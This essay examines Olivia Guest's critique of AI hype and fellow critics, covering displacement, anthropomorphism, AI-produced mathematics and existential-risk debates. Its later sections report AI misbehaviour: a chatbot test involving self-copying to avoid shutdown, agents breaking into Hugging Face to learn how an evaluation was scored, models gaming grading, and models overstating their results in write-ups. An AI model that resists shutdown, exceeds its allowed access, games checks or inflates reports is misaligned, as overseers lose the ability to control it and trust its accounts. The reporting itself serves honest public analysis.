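Guest largely drops this sensitivity to the user when discussing current systems, and classes LLMs used for essays, image generators used for art and chatbots used for company as displacement in every case. One reason is that users contribute almost nothing by writing a prompt, so they learn almost nothing. Another is that "it is never clear" whether a chatbot's output is what the user wanted, whereas anyone who can add can check a sum. Guest also points to the hidden labour of low-paid workers who refine the systems' output, and of everyone whose writing and pictures the companies took as data.

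The first two reasons depend on who is using the chatbot and for what. A student who has a chatbot write an essay is like the child with the calculator. A biologist who writes well in Portuguese and has a chatbot correct the English of a finished article looks more like the adult, and can check the result line by line. Guest's framework allows this distinction and, applied consistently, would classify some uses of chatbots as enhancement or replacement. The hidden labour would remain, but that is an objection to how companies treat workers, and it would apply equally to a chatbot that taught people to write.

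Calling displacement "harmful" also doesn't specify who is harmed or what the harm is compared with. Guest's historical example is the electronic computer, which displaced "human computers" such as the women who calculated trajectories for NASA. Those women lost skilled work and, for a long time, the credit for it, but few people would conclude that NASA should have done without electronic computers.

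The definition is more useful against anthropomorphism. When a chatbot supplies a reference to an article that doesn't exist, people say that it "hallucinated". Guest quotes a description of this word's success as "a major win for AI hype". To hallucinate is to misperceive, so the word suggests a mind that normally perceives the world but has made a mistake. If we think of AI as a relationship, we can say more plainly that a program generated a false reference and a person used it without checking. This makes it easier to ask who should have checked, and why a company sells a reference tool that generates false references.

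Guest applies similar reasoning to chatbots as companions. People used to defend violent video games by saying that players know the characters aren't real. If lonely users likewise know that a chatbot isn't a person, Guest argues, it will do them little or no good, and if they don't know, something has gone badly wrong. The first conclusion may not follow, because readers take comfort from characters in novels without believing they are real. A user could similarly know that a chatbot isn't a person and still feel better after using one.

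### Critical and uncritical use

On 4 October 2025, a psychologist who writes the Replicability-Index blog published two replies. One, *Against the "Against"*, responds to the position paper. It accepts the paper's warning about uncritical use but objects that the paper "collapses all AI use into 'uncritical adoption.'" The psychologist lists uses that involve considerable judgement: questioning a statistical model's assumptions, testing one's own arguments, getting started on a difficult text, and polishing English as a non-native speaker.

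The companion post, *Is Using AI in Science Really "Research Misconduct"?* (2025), disputes a stronger claim, which Guest and van Rooij made in a preprint for psychologists, that "ultimately, contemporary AI is research misconduct". The psychologist argues that this claim covers all uses of AI, so a single transparent and properly checked use would refute it. The post's example is a new regression method that AI suggested and the psychologist then tested on simulated data.

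The complaint is logically sound, and the open letter's wording supports it, since the letter calls AI models "not only useless to us, but also harmful". The posts themselves are a poor example of critical use, however. The psychologist wrote both with ChatGPT, "lightly edited" the companion post and takes full responsibility for it. Its postscript begins with ChatGPT's praise for the draft and an offer of "a polished version", which the psychologist apparently forgot to delete.

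Guest and the co-authors do not seem to have published an answer, but Guest's other writing suggests one. Both the human-centred AI paper and the tobacco page quote Valentina Ponomareva's 1998 essay on cosmonauts, in which she warns that crew members who only monitor automatic systems lose the skills they need when the systems fail. The psychologist, who learned statistics in the 1990s, can tell when ChatGPT makes a mistake, but a student who has learned it with ChatGPT from the start may not be able to. If so, critical use depends on expertise that uncritical use keeps people from acquiring, and a ban for beginners makes sense even if experts benefit. This argument would justify a narrower policy than the open letter's.

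The companion post also warns that researchers who refuse AI "will be left behind". The Radboud researchers attribute a message with almost the same wording to industry, but here an academic is describing personal experience. Marketing may have persuaded the psychologist, or the psychologist may have found the tools useful, and the account of hype offers no way to tell which. Some people accept parts of both positions. *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (2026), by a cosmologist, says that few doubt AI "will be indispensable" for handling the data from upcoming observatories.

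### Can AI produce academic work?

According to the Radboud press release, the researchers as a group say AI "is not able to produce actual, qualitative academic work", a claim that is easier to test than most. Guest repeats it on olivia.science as something "we" say.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Many mathematicians considered the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, the most important open problem in their subject, so proving it should count as academic work.

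One defence of the Radboud statement is that people did the essential part. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the process. Frank, a critic of AI hype, stresses in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026) that in other recent cases people gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. But Frank still calls the results an achievement, "full stop". Human doctoral students also start from a supervisor's problem and other people's papers.

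Sometimes the AI had little guidance. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for the results but regards them as real progress that mathematicians could build on once they understood the ideas. In First Proof, another 2026 test, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade answers from four AI systems. Seven of the ten problems got a passing grade, Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

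A better defence concerns the purpose of academic work. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." The first version of the proof had 17 million lines, more than anyone can read, so it established that the hypothesis is true without giving people much idea of why. A 76,000-line version followed within days, still far longer than a normal paper. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász replies that the aim should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries. Thurston's point is a good reason to keep training mathematicians, but it does not justify the Radboud statement, because universities have always counted a correct proof of an important theorem as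 academic work, even when it was ugly and hard to follow.

The statement holds up better outside mathematics. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. This is very close to the open letter's warning about convincing text from a system that is "unconcerned with truth". Lean can reject a false proof, but no equivalent program can reject an inflated conclusion in an ordinary research paper, so an expert in the field has to read it.

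Guest does not seem to have commented publicly on the mathematical results of autumn 2026. In the essay *Anxiety* (2 August 2026), Guest writes that universities exist to produce knowledge and educate, that AI "destroys both", and that it is "a fascist project". The Critical AI page on olivia.science still opens with Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could do only "whatever *we know how to order it to perform*". But nobody could have spelled out the steps for a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Guest's definition of AI as a relationship allows a more interesting response, that the work is real but credit for the proof also belongs to the generations of mathematicians whose work Claude learned from and to the volunteers who built Lean's library.

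## Existential risk, longtermism and Guest's fellow critics, 2021 to 2026

Several of Guest's fellow critics argue at length that if AI companies exaggerate what their products can do, they may also be exaggerating when they warn that AI could kill everyone. Guest has said much less about this.

### Three terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Existential risk* includes a permanent failure to reach some good state, so an unending worldwide dictatorship could count even if nobody died. The philosopher Émile Torres suspects that most people take the phrase to mean extinction, and in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* calls the technical definition far more controversial.

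Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Its best-known argument is arithmetical. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth

$$10^{16}\times 10^{-8}=10^{8}$$

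lives in expectation, or 100 million, which is far more than almost any present-day charity could hope to save.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the label TESCREAL for a group of ideologies that they see behind the pursuit of AGI. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to enhance humans with technology, and effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money.

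Worrying about extinction doesn't require any of these views, so arguments against longtermism don't by themselves show that people shouldn't worry about AI. If AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone alive, the expected death toll would be about 80 million, without counting future people.

### What Guest has said

Guest does not seem to have published a direct argument about human extinction or longtermism. The closest statement is a Mastodon post of 6 April 2026, in a thread about teaching AI literacy. Guest (@olivia@scholar.social, 2026) wrote that slow science, a movement for less hurried research, aims to reclaim the present and so save the future from the "foreclosure" that "AI fascists require". Guest added that "for all but fascists it's existential", because people want to "survive in the here and now" without destroying the planet. These priorities are roughly the reverse of a longtermist's,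 but the post does not mention longtermism or extinction by AI, and Guest seems to use "existential" in its everyday sense.

In the paper on human-centred AI, Guest quotes the anarchist George Woodcock, who in 1944 called the domination of humanity by its own creations "even more ridiculous" than the domination of people by people. Guest answers that today some humans dominate others through machines and through "religious-, conspiratorial-, or cult-like logic". On this view, the serious harm AI can cause is done by people. Guest doesn't discuss whether a system could escape its owners' control.

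The same paper objects to the idea that we live at a unique moment. People have said since the 1940s that computers are changing everything at unprecedented speed, and Guest asks how the present can be both unique and part of such an old cycle. The position paper by Guest and colleagues also rejects the claim "that this hype cycle is unique". Guest does not name longtermists here, but the objection would apply to them, since they often say that humanity stands at a crossroads between self-destruction and a glorious future. However, a history of similar claims is only weak evidence against the latest one. For example, people had predicted the end of the world for centuries before 1945, but nuclear weapons were still a new kind of danger.

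Elsewhere Guest stresses harms that are already happening. In Nautilus' *AI Might Not Harm Us in the Way You Think* (2025), Guest calls chatbots "actively harmful" and finds it "very scary" that people give them the kind of power they give to other people. Radboud University's *Critical AI Literacy (CAIL)* lists damage to public institutions, rising inequality, climate change, misinformation and lost professional skills. Not all of these harms are well established. The neuroscientist Sam Gilbert tells Nautilus that the evidence for "digital dementia", a lasting decline caused by relying on technology, is "extremely weak", and that chatbots are too new for anyone to have measured their long-term effects.

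One of Guest's own recommendations makes it harder to dismiss uncertain warnings. On the page that compares AI with tobacco, Guest points readers to *Late lessons from early warnings*, a European Environment Agency report on the harm done by neglecting the precautionary principle. Under this principle, governments should act against a serious possible harm before the proof is complete. People who want to slow AI development because of the risk of extinction rely on similar reasoning. Guest could reply that precaution needs a plausible hazard, but then the dispute is about what AI systems might become able to do, which can't be settled by examining the motives of the people giving the warning.

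### Bender, Gebru and Birhane

The best-known version of the marketing argument comes from Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna. In *The AI Con* (2025) they discuss "boosters", who promise that AI will solve humanity's problems, and "doomers", who fear that it will end humanity. They argue that both groups tell the same story, in which AI is becoming enormously powerful, and that both distract people from what companies are doing now. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a similar point about OpenAI's founding announcement of 2015, which said that human-level AI could do immense good or immense damage.

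Boosters and doomers do share that assumption, but this doesn't show whether it is true. A company that sells a strong painkiller and a doctor who warns about overdoses also agree that the drug is strong. OpenAI's announcement is also an awkward example, because OpenAI was then a non-profit with nothing to sell, though it did need donors and staff. CAUT's *The AI Con by Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna*, a review for Canadian university teachers, argues instead that the book covers too little of the economics behind the adoption of AI, and that teaching people to resist hype "has its place, but it's not enough".

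In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that nobody could properly test AGI for safety. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry, but AGI is supposed to do anything, so its uses are "undefined", as Jaiswal (2025) puts it in a summary of the same title. Gebru and Torres also ask why so many people want to build AGI anyway, and trace the goal to ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics.

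The two halves of this argument are independent. The testing argument is about engineering and gives a reason to think AGI would be dangerous. It brings Gebru and Torres close to the doomers, who also think that companies should not be building AGI. The historical argument may explain why some people want AGI, but the goal's ugly history doesn't make it unachievable, or make warnings from people in the same movement wrong.

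Brennan asks in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the label is informative. It probably indicates something about shared history and social circles, but it is much less useful for predicting what a person thinks companies should do, because it covers both people who want AGI as soon as possible and people who want governments to ban it.

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, has the best-documented link to Guest. In *Towards decolonising computational sciences* (2020), Birhane and Guest argue that the computational sciences still work against women of colour and that appointing a few individuals to diversity boards won't change this. As one example, they gave three blurred pictures of Birhane, who is a Black woman, to a program that sharpens photographs, and it "corrected" both her Blackness and her femininity. They also name founders of modern statistics, including Francis Galton, Karl Pearson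 and Ronald Fisher, as eugenicists, and warn that AI is helping to revive race science. The paper appeared more than three years before Gebru and Torres connected AGI with eugenics, and it thanks Gebru among the people who discussed or commented on drafts. In the April 2026 thread, olivia@scholar.social still recommends it as "self-critical AI literacy" for older learners. Guest's 2025 paper also cites Bender and Birhane on the hidden labour behind AI. These links don't show that Guest shares these critics' views on extinction.

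Birhane and Vinay Prabhu also studied racist and sexist labels in large image collections, one of which MIT later withdrew. In *Large Models of What?* (2024), Birhane and Marek McGann argue that treating LLMs as users of language is a mistake. They see language as something people do together, with their bodies and with something at stake, which no amount of text can fully capture.

The four critics therefore have different reasons for rejecting the industry's account. Bender and Hanna treat "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term, while Guest redefines it so broadly that it includes an alarm clock. Birhane and McGann deny that anyone could model language completely, whereas the intractability theorem assumes for the sake of argument that cognition is computation. If AGI is out of reach, as Guest and van Rooij hold, the problem of testing it for safety will never arise.

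### Can a warning be both useful to a company and true?

A statement that benefits the speaker can be true, but it is weaker evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is an extreme danger. A warning from a company that would give one 90% of the time if the danger were real, and 60% of the time if it were not, should raise that estimate only to about 14%. A warning from a speaker who would give one 90% of the time if the danger were real, but only 10% of the time if it were not, should raise it to 50%. These numbers are made up, but they show why the marketing argument is a reason to discount what companies say. It is not evidence that the danger is unreal, and it doesn't apply to people with nothing to sell.

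Nate Soares is the clearest example of such a person. He heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that sells no AI, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was warning about superintelligence before OpenAI existed. They want an international agreement between governments to stop companies from developing superintelligence, so their warnings are hard to explain as mere publicity for those companies.

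Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* attacks Yudkowsky and Soares on different grounds. It distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, from "final extinction", in which it dies out without leaving posthuman descendants. Someone who fears only final extinction might accept a future without human beings, which most people who hear a call to prevent extinction would not expect. This raises a fair question about values, but an AI that killed everyone next year would cause both kinds of extinction, so the distinction doesn't help estimate how likely that is.

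Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes a more general objection in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that ordinary hype is soon tested against reality, while "deep hype" makes promises about an undefined future that nobody can check, so it can attract investment for years. Belsunces Gonçalves also thinks deep hype serves a longtermist programme in which private companies present themselves as guardians of humanity's future. This account describes some predictions well, but it doesn't fit warnings with a deadline well.

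### Danger without a human-like mind

Critics of anthropomorphism have good reason to complain about how some people describe the danger from AI. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) discusses a test in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They then showed it an email that said the company was about to shut it down and explained how it might copy itself to another server. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". But the researchers had given the chatbot both a goal to pursue at all costs and a way to avoid being shut down, so the result is poor evidence of a human-like will to live.

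When Quanta asked whether Claude has a survival instinct, Hinton gave a better argument based on subgoals. A system that pursues almost any goal will do worse at it if someone switches it off. If the system can plan, it may therefore act to stay switched on, just as a chess program protects its queen. This doesn't require fear, consciousness or a mind like ours. Guest and Martin's argument about clocks even supports the point, because a mechanism unlike the human mind could also produce dangerous behaviour.

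In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They apparently did so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). The incident counts against the idea that loss of control is only a story, although a break-in is very far from extinction. Guest's 2025 paper warns readers not to imagine anything beyond "a machine obeying our formal instructions", but a program can follow its code exactly and still do what its makers tried to prevent. The incident also gives the critics some support, since a company chose to run these agents and failed to contain them.

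Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback, described a similar problem in *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026), which reports his view that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This supports the reading that at least some warnings are sincere. Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021, so he isn't a complete outsider, but he describes a mechanism that researchers can study and gives a date by which he could be proved wrong.

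The companies' own warnings are more ambiguous. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. It said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The same month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed government powers to block risky training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The timing may have helped the company, because investors may hear "dangerously fast progress" as "fast progress". But US law also requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, so an honest company and a cynical one might file similar documents. The timing is therefore only weak evidence that the warnings are marketing, and it applies only to companies that are selling shares.

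### Money, attention and regulation

The critics have a stronger case if they examine the effects of the warnings instead of claiming that the warnings are false. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, says that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley. An organization with no product can still have ties to the industry. Soares's institute, for instance, received early donations from the investor Peter Thiel, who also invested in DeepMind. Such funding can shape which questions researchers ask, as the critics say about universities.

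It is less clear that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. However, the experiments measured public concern, which is not limited in the way that a legislature's or foundation's time and money are. Nobody has to choose entirely between the two kinds of risk. AlgorithmWatch, for example, says it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI "as the sole focus".

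Refusing to discuss the future also has a drawback. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the political left has largely failed to engage seriously with AI and has left the debate to the right. If critics who know the industry's conflicts of interest stay out of arguments about advanced AI, the companies will have more influence over the rules.

That danger is real, because established companies can afford audits and licences that would ruin a small competitor, and they can help to write definitions that suit them. The suspicion also exists on the right. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios (December 2026) in *AI leaders beg*. The sensible test of each rule is whom it binds, who checks compliance and whether the company can refuse. A rule that lets outside evaluators stop a company's own training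 run could cost that company a great deal, while a licence that it already holds and its rivals can't afford would mostly protect it.
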